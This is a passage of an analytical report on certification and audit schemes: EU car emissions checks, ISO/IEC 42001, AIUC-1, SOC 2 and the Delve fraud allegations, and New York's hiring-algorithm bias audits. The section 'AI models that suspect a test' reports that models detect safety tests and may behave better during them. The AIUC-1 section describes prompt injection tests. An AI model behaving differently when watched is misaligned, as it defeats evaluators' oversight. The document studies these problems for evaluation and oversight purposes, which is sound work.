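Since September 2020 the Commission has been able to suspend or withdraw approvals, order recalls and, if no member state has already fined the company, fine it up to €30,000 per vehicle. These powers address the risk that an authority will be reluctant to punish a company that pays its fees or employs many of its country's citizens.

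Fuel use is now checked much more thoroughly. Since 2021, new cars with combustion engines, including plug-in hybrids, have had to carry a meter that records the fuel they burn and the distance they travel. Garages and inspection centres read the meters if the owner consents, and manufacturers and member states pass the data on. The European Environment Agency (2026) published the latest data in September, covering 9.9 million cars and vans registered between 2021 and 2024. Manufacturers still supply much of the data, but they must prove that the meters are accurate, and tuning a car for a 30-minute laboratory test does not change what its meter records over several years.

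### What the meters show

Díaz and colleagues analysed an earlier release, covering about eight million cars. They define the gap so that 100% means real emissions were twice the official value.

| Year of first registration | Gap for petrol and diesel cars, including ordinary hybrids | Gap for plug-in hybrids |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 18% | 265% |
| 2022 | 18% | 323% |
| 2023 | 19% | 401% |

ICCT had earlier reported a 14% gap based on drivers' records. The carmakers' association ACEA told Euractiv that such records were "not fully representative" and that only the on-board meters were an official source. The meters then showed a larger gap. Company cars may explain the difference, because few of their drivers keep records on Spritmonitor. The rise from 18% to 19% is less certain than the size of the gap, because the data covered only 13% of the cars registered in 2023.

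Plug-in hybrids do so badly because of an assumption in the official calculation. These cars have a battery that the owner can charge from the mains, and an engine for longer trips. The laboratory measures emissions in both modes, and the regulation combines them:

official emissions = U × emissions in battery mode + (1 − U) × emissions in engine mode

A plug-in hybrid's official emissions figure depends heavily on the utility factor (U), the share of distance that the regulation assumes drivers cover in battery mode. Real drivers charge their cars less often than the regulation assumes. T&E's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim* reports that plug-in hybrids registered in 2024 emitted 145 grams per kilometre on the road, compared with an official 24. Conventional cars emitted 169. If a plug-in hybrid emitted nothing in battery mode and 169 grams in engine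 mode, the official figure would imply that drivers covered 86% of their distance on the battery, and the real figure would imply 14%. The true shares are probably closer together, since the engine often helps in battery mode.

Carmakers can benefit from the error in U without cheating. The remedy is to correct U, which the European Union had planned to do in steps. T&E's *Still smoking* reports that after the first correction in 2025, carmakers gave some models a longer electric range, which offset three-quarters of the rise in those models' official emissions. The next step was due on 29 November 2026. The day before, the Commission proposed postponing it until 2030 for plug-in hybrids that can travel at least 80 kilometres on the battery (Potter, *EU Freezes Tougher Plug-In Hybrid Emissions Rules Until 2030*). Carmakers had lobbied against the correction. A committee of member states will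 vote on the proposal on 8 December, according to LeRaffl's blog post *Good on Paper* (2026). The meter readings have made the error public but have not yet led to its being fixed.

### Did the penalties change conduct?

In the United States, Volkswagen agreed to pay a civil penalty of $1.45 billion and a criminal fine of $2.8 billion, and to spend nearly $5 billion more on reducing pollution and promoting electric cars. It also had to repair most of the affected cars or take them off the market.

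European penalties were less consistent. By February 2019 no member state had fined a carmaker for breaking the approval rules, and the Commission had opened proceedings against Germany, Spain, Luxembourg and the United Kingdom for not penalising Volkswagen. Volkswagen did agree to pay €1 billion in Lower Saxony, and its subsidiary Audi €800 million in Bavaria, partly for failures of supervision. Italy fined the group €5 million, and the Dutch consumer authority fined it €450,000, the maximum it could impose.

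The recalls did little to reduce air pollution. Motoring clubs tested nine repaired cars and found that the new software had cut nitrogen oxides by an average of 25% on a simulated motorway drive, but emissions were still several times the laboratory limit.

New diesel cars became much cleaner in Europe even though there had been no fines under the approval rules there. The road test is the most likely reason, since a company cannot sell a model that fails it. Fear of a fine as large as those in America may also have helped, and nobody can separate the two effects.

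The penalty for excess carbon dioxide may even have encouraged carmakers to improve their test results instead of their cars' emissions on the road. A carmaker that misses its target pays €95 for each excess gram, multiplied by the number of cars it registered that year. An excess of two grams across 200,000 cars would therefore cost it €38 million. But the excess is calculated from official emissions, so a company can avoid the penalty by doing better in the test. Díaz and colleagues estimate that between 2018 and 2023 the official emissions of new cars with combustion engines fell by 16%, while their real emissions fell by 1%. Real emissions across all new cars fell by 15%, because more people bought fully electric ones, which have no exhaust emissions. The targets probably contributed to the shift to electric cars, as did subsidies and better batteries.

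### AI models that suspect a test

People who evaluate AI models have begun to report a similar problem. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that some recent models often suspect they are being tested. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI has found this in its own models. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, a certifier that relies on tests before release may approve a model that behaves worse once people are using it.

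The parallel with Volkswagen is only partial, because its engineers wrote software to deceive regulators, whereas an AI model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. A model that detects signs of a test may also behave no differently. But an evaluator who sees only good behaviour during a test cannot easily tell whether it would continue elsewhere, just as regulators could not tell from a clean laboratory result whether a diesel car met the standard on the road.

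The best remedy for cars was to measure them in ordinary use. That will be harder for AI, partly because no meter can record harmful conduct as simply as it can record litres of fuel. The AI Security Institute also finds that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

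## ISO/IEC 42001 and SOC 2: certificates of procedures for AI and security

The main international certificate for AI, ISO/IEC 42001, covers an organisation's procedures, which are easier to audit than the conduct of its systems. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission published this standard for managing AI in December 2023. It requires an organisation to have an AI policy, name the people responsible, assess risks, keep records, audit itself and correct the faults it finds. It sets no maximum error rate and does not require a system to treat men and women equally, so a certified company could still sell a biased hiring tool.

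A company seeking such a management-system certificate also decides much of what the auditor will check it against. It sets its own objectives and threshold for acceptable risk. An annex lists 38 controls, and the company may leave some out if it gives reasons in writing. It also chooses the scope, which was four of its AI services when Amazon Web Services announced its certificate in November 2024. The rules for certifiers forbid a holder to put the certifier's mark on a product, since nobody has certified the product, but a badge on the company's website can easily give the impression that someone has.

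### What an auditor learns from an impact assessment

Under ISO/IEC 42001, the company that sells clinics a chatbot for patients' questions must have a procedure for assessing how the chatbot could affect individuals, groups and society, including through foreseeable misuse. It must record the results, use them when deciding how to handle risks, and repeat the assessment at planned intervals or when it proposes a significant change.

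An auditor can find out whether the company did all this. The auditor can compare the date of the assessment with the date of release, ask who took part, look for the actions that were supposed to follow, and check whether the company repeated the assessment when it switched to a new language model.

Suppose the assessment mentions that some patients may put off seeing a doctor, rates this as unlikely and accepts the risk. If the company followed its own procedure, it has probably met the requirement. A good auditor would ask what the rating was based on, and could report a finding if the assessment ignored 30 cases of late treatment in the complaints file. But the auditor does not measure how many patients delayed treatment, and the standard sets no figure to compare such a count with. The auditor can therefore conclude that the company considered this harm, but not that the harm is rare.

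That has some value. A company that has recorded and accepted a danger will find it hard to plead ignorance later, and some companies will fix a problem once they have to describe it. But a patient would expect much more from the words "certified for responsible AI".

### Who holds the certificate and who checks the certifiers

Anthropic announced in January 2025 that Schellman, an American audit firm, had certified it. Google and Microsoft also hold certificates for some of their AI services. Companies of this size probably had many of the required procedures already, so their certificates are weak evidence that the standard changed anything.

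National accreditation bodies check the certifiers. The British body, UKAS, has been developing accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems. In July 2025 ISO added ISO/IEC 42006, a companion standard specific to certifiers of AI management systems. More firms are entering the market. O'Bannon (2026), in *Aprio Accredited to Certify Organizations On International AI Governance Standard*, reports that an American accounting firm gained accreditation, presumably for ISO/IEC 42001.

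Accreditation is optional for certifiers, and an unaccredited firm can sell a certificate that looks much like an accredited one. ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* mentions CertCheck, a UKAS service that British buyers can use to look for accredited certifiers. But accreditation doesn't guarantee a reliable certificate, since the certifier that approved the Karachi factory was accredited.

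### The EU AI Act's conformity assessment

The certificate does not satisfy the European Union's AI Act. Before selling a "high-risk" system, such as one for hiring or credit scoring, the provider must show that it meets the law, a step called conformity assessment. For most of the uses that the Act lists, and usually for hiring tools, the provider assesses its own system, signs a declaration and applies the CE mark. An outside body takes part for some biometric systems, and for AI in products that already need outside approval, as many medical devices do. Authorities can demand the provider's files and impose fines.

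These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses. The digital omnibus, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, moves the date to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Authorities presume that a provider following a European harmonised standard meets the requirements of the EU AI Act that the standard covers. ISO/IEC 42001 is not a harmonised standard, so certification does not bring this presumption. European standards bodies have been drafting a separate standard for the quality management system that the Act requires. The Act addresses the risks each system poses to people's health, safety and rights, whereas an organisation using ISO/IEC 42001 may also weigh risks to its own business and decide how much risk to accept. A certified company will have some of the paperwork ready, but it still has to do the assessment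 the Act requires.

### What older certificates of procedures achieved

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of how certified and uncertified companies' AI systems behave. The best available evidence comes from ISO 14001, the environmental standard that Cihon and colleagues cited in favour of certifying AI. It has a similar structure to ISO/IEC 42001 and has existed since 1996.

Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Covenants with Weak Swords*, studied more than 3,000 American facilities legally classed as major sources of air pollution. The "weak sword" is the standard's enforcement. Outside auditors visit, but certificate holders need not publish the results and face only light penalties. Certified facilities still reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones. This held after the researchers accounted for each facility's earlier emissions and legal compliance record, and tried to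 correct for the possibility that facilities already on course to improve were more likely to seek the certificate.

The study is good evidence that a certificate of procedures can improve results, though that last correction depends on assumptions about why facilities join. The setting also helped, because American law already required these plants to report their toxic emissions, and regulators could punish them for breaking pollution limits. Managers who set up new procedures therefore had a number to reduce and a reason to reduce it, whereas most companies that certify their management of AI have no such number.

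Aravind and Christmann (2011) compared certified facilities in *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification*. Some used the standard's practices in their daily work, while others practised the standard poorly. Those that practised it well had better environmental results. An average improvement among certified facilities can therefore come mostly from those that practise the standard well, and a buyer cannot tell from the certificate whether a supplier is one of them.

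### AIUC-1: repeated tests of AI agents

A newer scheme, AIUC-1, tests the AI itself. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, launched it in 2025 for AI agents, systems that take actions such as sending emails or issuing refunds. The scheme has more than 50 controls, and AIUC repeats its technical tests every three months between annual audits, according to Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. The tests cover threats such as prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the agent reads.

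Quarterly tests suit AI better than an annual visit, because a developer can replace the model behind an agent overnight. They also show whether the agent followed the hidden instruction, which no procedure can show. But Zeltser notes that the scheme does not define "AI agent", so the seller decides what to submit. Zeltser also notes that documents alone can satisfy some of the controls on safety and society. The certificate reflects only the annual audit, so a buyer who wants the latest quarterly result has to ask for it.

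The larger problem is that AIUC writes the criteria, accredits the auditors, does the technical testing, issues the certificates and sells insurance to certified companies. It combines even more roles than TRUSTe did. The seller of the agent chooses the auditor, who collects the other evidence.

AIUC's founders reply that the insurance keeps them honest, since they lose money if a certified agent causes damage. This is a better argument than most certifiers can offer. TRUSTe, for example, paid nothing when a member sent its users spam. But the argument holds only for losses that AIUC insures. If an agent gives some customers worse service and they never find out or never claim, AIUC loses nothing. The argument also fails for any holder that takes the certificate without the insurance.

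### What a SOC 2 report covers

Companies that buy software from other companies usually ask for a different document, a SOC 2 report. It is an accounting firm's opinion on a supplier's controls over security and, if the supplier chooses, over matters such as privacy and availability. The AICPA, the professional body of American accountants, sets the rules. Suppliers advertise the report much like a certification label, although it is not strictly a certification.

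In a Type I report, the accountant gives an opinion on whether the controls were suitably designed on a given date. A Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually three to twelve months. Suppose the medical chatbot company has a rule that people who leave lose their access to patients' data within a day. For a Type I report, the accountant examines the rule and how the company applies it. For a Type II report, the accountant might pick 25 people at random from everyone who left in the past six months and check when the company closed each account.

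Even an honest test of this kind can miss a problem. If 5% of leavers kept their access, the chance that a random sample of 25 includes none of them is:

0.95²⁵ ≈ 0.28

More than a quarter of the time, the accountant would find nothing wrong. SOC 2 reports therefore offer reasonable assurance, not certainty.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 | SOC 2 Type II |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Procedures for managing AI | An AI agent and the controls around it | Controls over security and related matters |
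| Examiner | Certifier | Auditor, with AIUC doing the technical tests | Accounting firm |
| Who oversees the examiner | National accreditation body, if the certifier is accredited | AIUC | State licensing boards and AICPA's peer review |
| Repetition | Surveillance audit about once a year, renewal after three years | Tests every quarter, audit every year | Usually a new report every year |

Suppliers normally show the full SOC 2 report only to customers who promise to keep it confidential, because it describes their defences. Since the public sees only a badge and a customer sees one report, few outsiders can compare many reports. The most serious accusations yet against this part of the industry arose from such a comparison.

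### The allegations against Delve

Delve sells software that helps companies prepare for SOC 2 and similar audits. Two MIT students dropped out in 2023 to found it, and it soon reached a $300 million valuation, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). In March 2026 a writer using the name DeepDelver accused Delve of faking compliance for hundreds of customers.

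The affair had begun in December, when a few hundred customers received an anonymous email saying that a Google spreadsheet had exposed their confidential audit reports and that the reports were fraudulent. DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, writes as an employee of one of these customers who shared information with users at other customers. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) summarises the main findings from the leaked files. Of 494 SOC 2 reports, 493 allegedly had nearly identical wording, including the same grammatical errors. All 259 Type II reports allegedly gave the auditor's conclusions in the same words, with the same word missing from one sentence. Some conclusions were allegedly written before the period they covered had ended.

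DeepDelver also says that Delve's software supplied minutes of board meetings that had never happened, a list of ten standard risks and three ready-made security incidents, all of which the customer could accept unchanged. A public page listing the customer's security measures was allegedly complete before the customer had done any work. It included a penetration test, in which experts try to break in, and exercises in recovering lost data, but the customer never carried out either. More than 99% of Delve's recent customers allegedly went to the same two audit firms, which DeepDelver accuses of signing whatever Delve gave them.

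The claim about dates is more serious than the others. Accountants use standard wording for their opinions, so identical conclusions could come from honest audits, and a shared typing error shows only that the reports came from the same template. But nobody can truthfully report how a control worked over six months before the six months are up. If the files show conclusions written before the period ended, a shared template cannot explain them.

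As in Gujarat, the low price was also a warning sign. DeepDelver reports that Delve first asked $15,000 for SOC 2 alone, then offered $6,000 for SOC 2, certification to ISO 27001 (the security counterpart of ISO/IEC 42001) and a 200-hour penetration test. Even if the whole $6,000 had gone to the penetration test, it would have paid only $30 an hour.

The customers were also partly at fault. DeepDelver's own company knowingly adopted inaccurate security policies because it had no time to rewrite them. This is decoupling by the label holder, and it would have been wrong even if Delve and the auditors had been honest.

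### Delve's reply

In *Response to Misleading Claims*, Delve denies that it issues reports or produces fake evidence. It says that independent, licensed auditors test the controls and write the final opinions, and that reports look alike because companies follow the same standards. It also says that the board minutes were templates for customers to edit, and that customers could bring their own auditor.

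In a later, more apologetic statement, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, chief executive Kaushik admits that Delve grew too fast and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". He says that Delve has removed some audit firms from its network and stopped all automation that interacts with audits. But he maintains that the posts mix fabricated claims with selected screenshots, and that an attacker became a customer under false pretences to steal the data.

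The two sides agree on some important facts. Kaushik calls the leaked file "our audit tracking spreadsheet", so it appears to be genuine, however it got out. Delve accepts that it supplied pre-written minutes and that its software provided a draft of the audit report. The two sides still dispute whether the drafts already contained the auditor's conclusions, and whether auditors tested anything before signing. The changes Kaushik announced fit poorly with Delve's earlier assurance that its auditors were established, independent firms, though they do not prove fraud.

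Delve has offered every customer a free repeat audit and a free penetration test, and Kaushik reports that a significant number have accepted. The repeat audits resemble the backchecks in Gujarat, except that Delve itself introduces the new auditors. If Delve published how many of the original reports the repeat audits confirmed, outsiders would learn more than they have from either side's statements, but Kaushik gives no such results.

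### What customers, investors and accountants did

Delve customers Lovable, Wispr Flow and 11x, all AI companies, quickly announced moves to rival platforms, according to 1 Smart Business Story's *The Delve Scandal*. Scape's *Our response to the Delve compliance report* (2026), published within about a day of the accusations, says that the company's security controls "exist and operate independently of Delve". That may well be true, but the compliance report was supposed to give customers more than the supplier's word.

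Y Combinator, the start-up programme that had backed Delve, removed the company from its directory. According to Hills, Y Combinator's head, Garry Tan, said that it had asked Delve to leave because trust had broken down. Delve's co-founder Selin Kocalar described this as "parting ways". The departure of a customer or investor does not prove the allegations, since both have reason to avoid a scandal even if the allegations are false.

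Court cases may reveal more, because a lawsuit can force a company to hand over documents, which customers and journalists cannot do. Mercor, which hires people to train AI models, had a data breach connected with malicious code in LiteLLM, a widely used software package. Infinity Compliance reports that LiteLLM has since switched from Delve to a competitor, Vanta, for its certifications. One lawsuit over the breach names Delve as a defendant along with Mercor and the maker of LiteLLM, according to a Business Insider article that CorrMag reposted. A breach does not show that a security report was false, because good controls sometimes fail.

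AICPA says it is looking into the allegations against an unnamed "compliance vendor", but its notice makes no finding of guilt. It can discipline accountants who are its members, and it refers unlicensed firms to the state boards that regulate accountancy, but it cannot discipline a software company.

AICPA has also changed how accountants check one another. Firms in its programme undergo a peer review every three years, according to AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025). A reviewer who opened only one SOC 2 file could not have known that hundreds of others looked the same. In May 2026 AICPA told reviewers that one file is often not enough. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* explains that reviewers who see warning signs, such as implausibly fast audits, should consider examining several reports, often about five, and comparing their risk assessments,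 sample sizes and tests. If these are identical, the reviewer will probably conclude that the audits broke professional standards, and the firm may have to let an outsider review its work.

This change is sensible and costs little, but it mainly catches careless copying. A dishonest firm could have a language model write each report differently, and the reviewer would then have to check the evidence to see whether the tests took place. Three years is also a long time when one platform can send hundreds of customers to the same auditor.

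The Journal of Accountancy reports that the AICPA is also consulting on new criteria for SOC 2 until mid-January. DeepDelver's complaint is that nobody checked whether organisations met the existing criteria, and better criteria would not have prevented that.

A leaked spreadsheet brought the matter to light after peer review and the customers' purchasing departments had missed it. The companies that had relied on the reports could not have compared them on their own. AICPA could reduce this dependence on leaks by requiring firms to deposit every SOC 2 report in a confidential archive and searching it for copied results. Suppliers' defences would stay secret, and the search would take minutes. ISO/IEC 42001 needs a similar check, since platforms such as Vanta already sell help with that certificate too.

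### Britain's plan for AI auditors

The British government considered the quality of AI auditors before the Delve affair. The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, counts 524 companies in the UK market for AI assurance, which includes audits, tests and certification. Independent firms make up a relatively small part of that market.

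The department considered three ways to raise quality, according to the law firm Burges Salmon: registering or certifying individual practitioners, certifying their methods, and accrediting their firms. It chose to begin with individuals and leave the other two for later. One reason to wait is that an accreditation body needs technical standards to judge firms against, and ICAEW, a British accountants' body, notes that few yet exist for AI.

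Progress has been slow. In June 2026 the government launched a consortium with BCS, the chartered institute for IT, to develop the profession (Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* describes its tasks). BCS's *AI assurance* lists a voluntary code of ethics, a registration process and a definition of the skills an AI auditor needs. According to techUK's *One year on*, work on the code and the skills framework was under way a year after the roadmap. Private schemes have moved faster. The British standards body BSI began offering several new schemes in October (Singal, 2026, *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*).

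Starting with skills makes sense if auditors fail mainly because they don't understand AI. Evidence from other fields suggests that they more often fail because of who pays them, as the well-qualified auditors in Gujarat did. A voluntary code of ethics may help an auditor who wants to resist a client, but it cannot stop the client from hiring someone else.

Another of the consortium's tasks, mapping what information auditors need from the companies they examine, looks more promising. An auditor who can see a model's logs and test results, rather than just a folder of templates, has a chance of discovering that a policy exists only on paper. But the map will not give auditors a right to that information, and the roadmap does not oblige companies to have their AI audited, whereas New York City requires audits of some hiring software.

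## Hiring algorithms in New York: an audit law with little enforcement

New York City was the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. The city passed Local Law 144 in 2021 and began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. It covers software that employers use to screen job applicants or choose whom to promote. Employers publish the auditor's figures so that job seekers can avoid biased tools, which should push employers and vendors towards fairer ones. The law creates no certification label, and no certifier decides whether a tool passes.

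### What the law requires

The law applies only to tools that use machine learning or similar techniques and that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a tool meets the second condition if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors.

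An employer with such a tool must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year, publish a summary of the latest audit, and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. Breaking these rules can cost $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. A single violation that lasted all year would cost at most $547,500, but the law does not specify whether to count violations by tool, applicant or job advertisement.

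The main figure in the audit is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of one group / selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose 600 men and 400 women apply for a job, and the software passes 180 of the men and 90 of the women to the next stage. The selection rates are 30% for men and 22.5% for women, so the impact ratio for women is 22.5 / 30 = 0.75. If a tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median. The auditor calculates ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations such as Black women. The auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

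Under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum. The employer in the example must publish the 0.75 but can keep using the software, and the same would be true if the ratio were 0.2. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces Local Law 144, confirms in *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) that the law requires no specific action after a bad result, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

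The audit also doesn't have to cover age or disability. In 2023 iTutorGroup agreed to pay $365,000 to settle the first federal case about bias in a hiring algorithm, which had automatically rejected older applicants. The ratios New York requires would not have revealed this bias.

### Few audits, but no count of breaches

In autumn 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for audits and notices as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) reports that of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 a notice. Of the 267 that were advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. The sample came largely from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent other kinds of work.

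The other employers did not necessarily break the law. An employer without a published audit may use no such software, or may have decided that its software falls outside the law. It may still be looking for an auditor, or have posted the audit where the students didn't find it. It may also be hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". Outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that don't, because they don't know how many the law covers.

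Two employers could use the same software and have different duties under the law. If one gives the software's score a weight of 50%, the interview 30% and experience 20%, the law applies because the score counts for more than any other criterion. If the other gives the score and the interview 40% each, the law does not apply, provided the score never overrules the other criteria. Applicants to both employers fill in the same online form and cannot tell whether the law applies.

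When the researchers asked employers whether they had missed anything, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them. One employer said it used hiring algorithms elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York. The law therefore seems to have changed at least one company's conduct, though nobody knows whether its human recruiters are fairer than the algorithms.

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. This may be because most of the tools were fair, but employers also have a reason to hide bad results. A low ratio could help a rejected applicant sue for discrimination, and losing that case could cost the employer far more than the city's fine. Several auditors said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer took down an audit with ratios below 0.8, though possibly because it had stopped using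 the tool.

Many employers and vendors evidently did publish figures that could embarrass them. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) examined a larger collection, of 116 audits published by November 2024, and found that 53% had at least one ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because each audit reports ratios for many groups and a single low ratio puts it among the 53%. Low ratios can also occur by chance in small groups.

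### How auditors got their data

For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 people who worked with the new law, most of them providers of audits or related services. Auditors commonly had trouble getting data. The law puts the audit duty on the employer, but the software vendor often holds the data and has no duty to hand it over. Some vendors worried about trade secrets or sensitive information, and non-disclosure agreements between vendors and employers also limited access. One auditor described having to be "aggressive with the vendor".

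Some employers had no record of applicants' sex or race. The city forbids auditors to guess these, but interviewees said that some auditors inferred them from names. One client assumed that half its applicants were women because half the country's population is female. Auditors with good data could still choose which part to use, and one interviewee said that an auditor acting in bad faith "could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". The city lets employers limit the data to a particular region or period if the summary discloses the data's source. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) also notes that the rules largely let auditors decide how to examine the algorithm and interpret the evidence.

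Gerchick and colleagues found that 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. These gaps can greatly affect the results. Suppose 100 more women apply to the employer in the example above without stating their sex. If the software rejects them all, the selection rate for women is 90 / 500 = 18%, and the ratio falls from 0.75 to 0.6. If it selects them all, the rate is 190 / 500 = 38%, and men, at 30%, become the disadvantaged group.

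When Gerchick and colleagues made the same extreme assumption about the real audits, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of sex and race as the others, 28% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. Even at that rate, a published ratio just above 0.8 is poor evidence that a tool treats people equally.

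Auditors without enough real data may use test data, for which the city sets no standards. At least one audit used scores from a random number generator. Random scores will average about the same for every group, so they can't show whether the real software is biased.

The rules also allow employers that use the same tool to pool their data, which probably explains why reports posted by JetBlue, Pfizer and others contained some identical results. In the Delve affair, by contrast, identical SOC 2 reports were a warning sign. The drawback of pooling is that an applicant to one company may be reading figures that come mostly from other companies.

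### What counts as independent

Under the city's rules, an auditor cannot work for the employer or the vendor, have a financial interest in either, or have helped to develop or use the tool. The employer can still choose and pay the auditor, which creates the same conflict of interest as in Gujarat. The city does not approve auditors or keep a list of them.

The people Groves and colleagues interviewed disagreed about what it meant for an auditor to be independent. Some thought an auditor could also advise a client on reducing bias, and one argued that working closely with clients on their data made the audit better. Others thought an auditor should only assess the tool, and two pointed out that American law bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. Interviewees also reported that some employers had used another of their own departments as the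 auditor, which the city's rules clearly forbid.

Several interviewees said the law had given them a chance to interest clients in wider changes to how they used AI, so their advice may have done some good. But an auditor who has helped fix a tool is then partly checking their own work.

### Complaints about an invisible breach

The city relied mainly on complaints to find employers that broke the law. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection invites complaints about missing audits, summaries and notices on its page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, and asks for the name and type of the tool. Applicants who received no notice will seldom know that the employer used a tool, so people are least likely to report the worst breaches.

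In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported that the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 had been ineffective. The department had received very few complaints. When state auditors called the city's general helpline to report problems with hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the helpline told one caller to complain to the employer. They write for DCI, a consulting firm that sells these bias audits and would gain from stricter enforcement, but DLA Piper's account of the findings is similar.

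The department had also reviewed 32 companies with published audits and found one problem. State auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and the way companies posted results. City staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which was available to help. The 17 violations are only potential, but the gap suggests that the city's review was superficial. Because both reviews covered only companies that had published audits, neither could measure how many employers had failed to publish a required audit.

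The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. The first point is weak, because an agency that waits for complaints will find little evidence of violations that applicants cannot see. The department accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions, better tracking of complaints, technical help from the technology office, and interviews and demonstrations of tools where appropriate. But it declined to study why so few people complained, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations that the state auditors had found.

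Sources disagree on whether the department can investigate without a complaint. Wright and colleagues say the law gives it no such power, whereas Timko and Schmidt report that the Comptroller considered proactive enforcement allowed but rarely used. City staff can at least read the audits on companies' websites.

### What changed in 2026

The department's new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm alert published in November, reports that the department now has more money and staff and a new research and analytics division. The alert lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to make an inventory of their hiring tools.

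This makes fines under Local Law 144 more likely, but there is little sign of them so far. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they published in 2025. Cunningham and Witt (2026), in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, still described enforcement as "quiet" in August and mentioned no fines, though they warned employers not to take the quiet as a sign of low risk. The New York City Council also passed *Local Law No. 25* (2026), which orders a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees.

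### Weak enforcement or narrow criteria?

The Comptroller's findings suggest that the law failed for lack of enforcement, and the published audits support this. Employers must state when they began using a tool, but Gerchick and colleagues could not find this date in 86% of the audits. Some of these audits came from vendors, which do not have to publish the date. Even so, a city official could have found many of the omissions by reading the published audits. Only 13 of the 25 audit reports that the researchers found for 2023 had a successor in 2024, although some employers may have stopped using the tool.

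Perfect enforcement would have corrected these faults without making the tools fair. An employer could hire an honest auditor, publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool. Another could lawfully avoid the audit by giving the software's score slightly less weight. Larger fines would not remove these weaknesses, because they are in the law's criteria.

The best defence of the criteria is that the city only needs to measure bias, because other laws already punish discrimination. But those laws give employers with the worst results the strongest reason to hide them. Wright and colleagues suggest covering every tool that gives applicants a simplified score or ranking, regardless of how the employer says it uses the result. Gerchick and colleagues want employers to send their audits to a public archive. Together, these changes would make a missing audit much easier to notice and harder to excuse.

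A minimum ratio would address the bias itself, but 0.8 is an arbitrary threshold, and auditors who can choose their data could reach it on paper. Other states have taken different approaches. Cunningham and Witt report that since January 2026 Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, even if unintended. Connecticut's new law, which applies from October 2027, requires employers to tell people about the tools but not to audit them for bias.

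The narrow criteria seem to be the more serious problem, since they would let biased tools stay in use even if every employer obeyed the law. But they may not be the main reason so few audits exist. The city could find out by asking a random sample of large employers how much weight they give to software scores. Better enforcement could help a good deal if many are covered but have no audit, while the city would have to rewrite the law if most are lawfully exempt.

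## How to check whether an AI organisation keeps its criteria

New York's bias audits give the public a ratio, often from data that the employer or vendor selected, and no ratio counts as a breach. A better check starts from the breach. Somebody decides in advance what a broken criterion would look like, then looks for it where the organisation has not arranged the evidence. A scheme owner, regulator or journalist could proceed like this:

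1. Rewrite the criterion as a claim about something an outsider could observe.
2. Write down what evidence would refute the claim, and how much of it would be enough.
3. Choose a source of evidence that the organisation does not control.
4. Check a random sample of cases, without telling the organisation which ones.
5. Have somebody else repeat some of the auditor's tests, as the backcheckers did in Gujarat.
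6. Publish the result for each criterion, with the number of cases checked and anything the auditor could not examine.
7. Impose a penalty that the rules set out beforehand.

A journalist cannot demand internal records or withdraw a label, but can do most of the rest.

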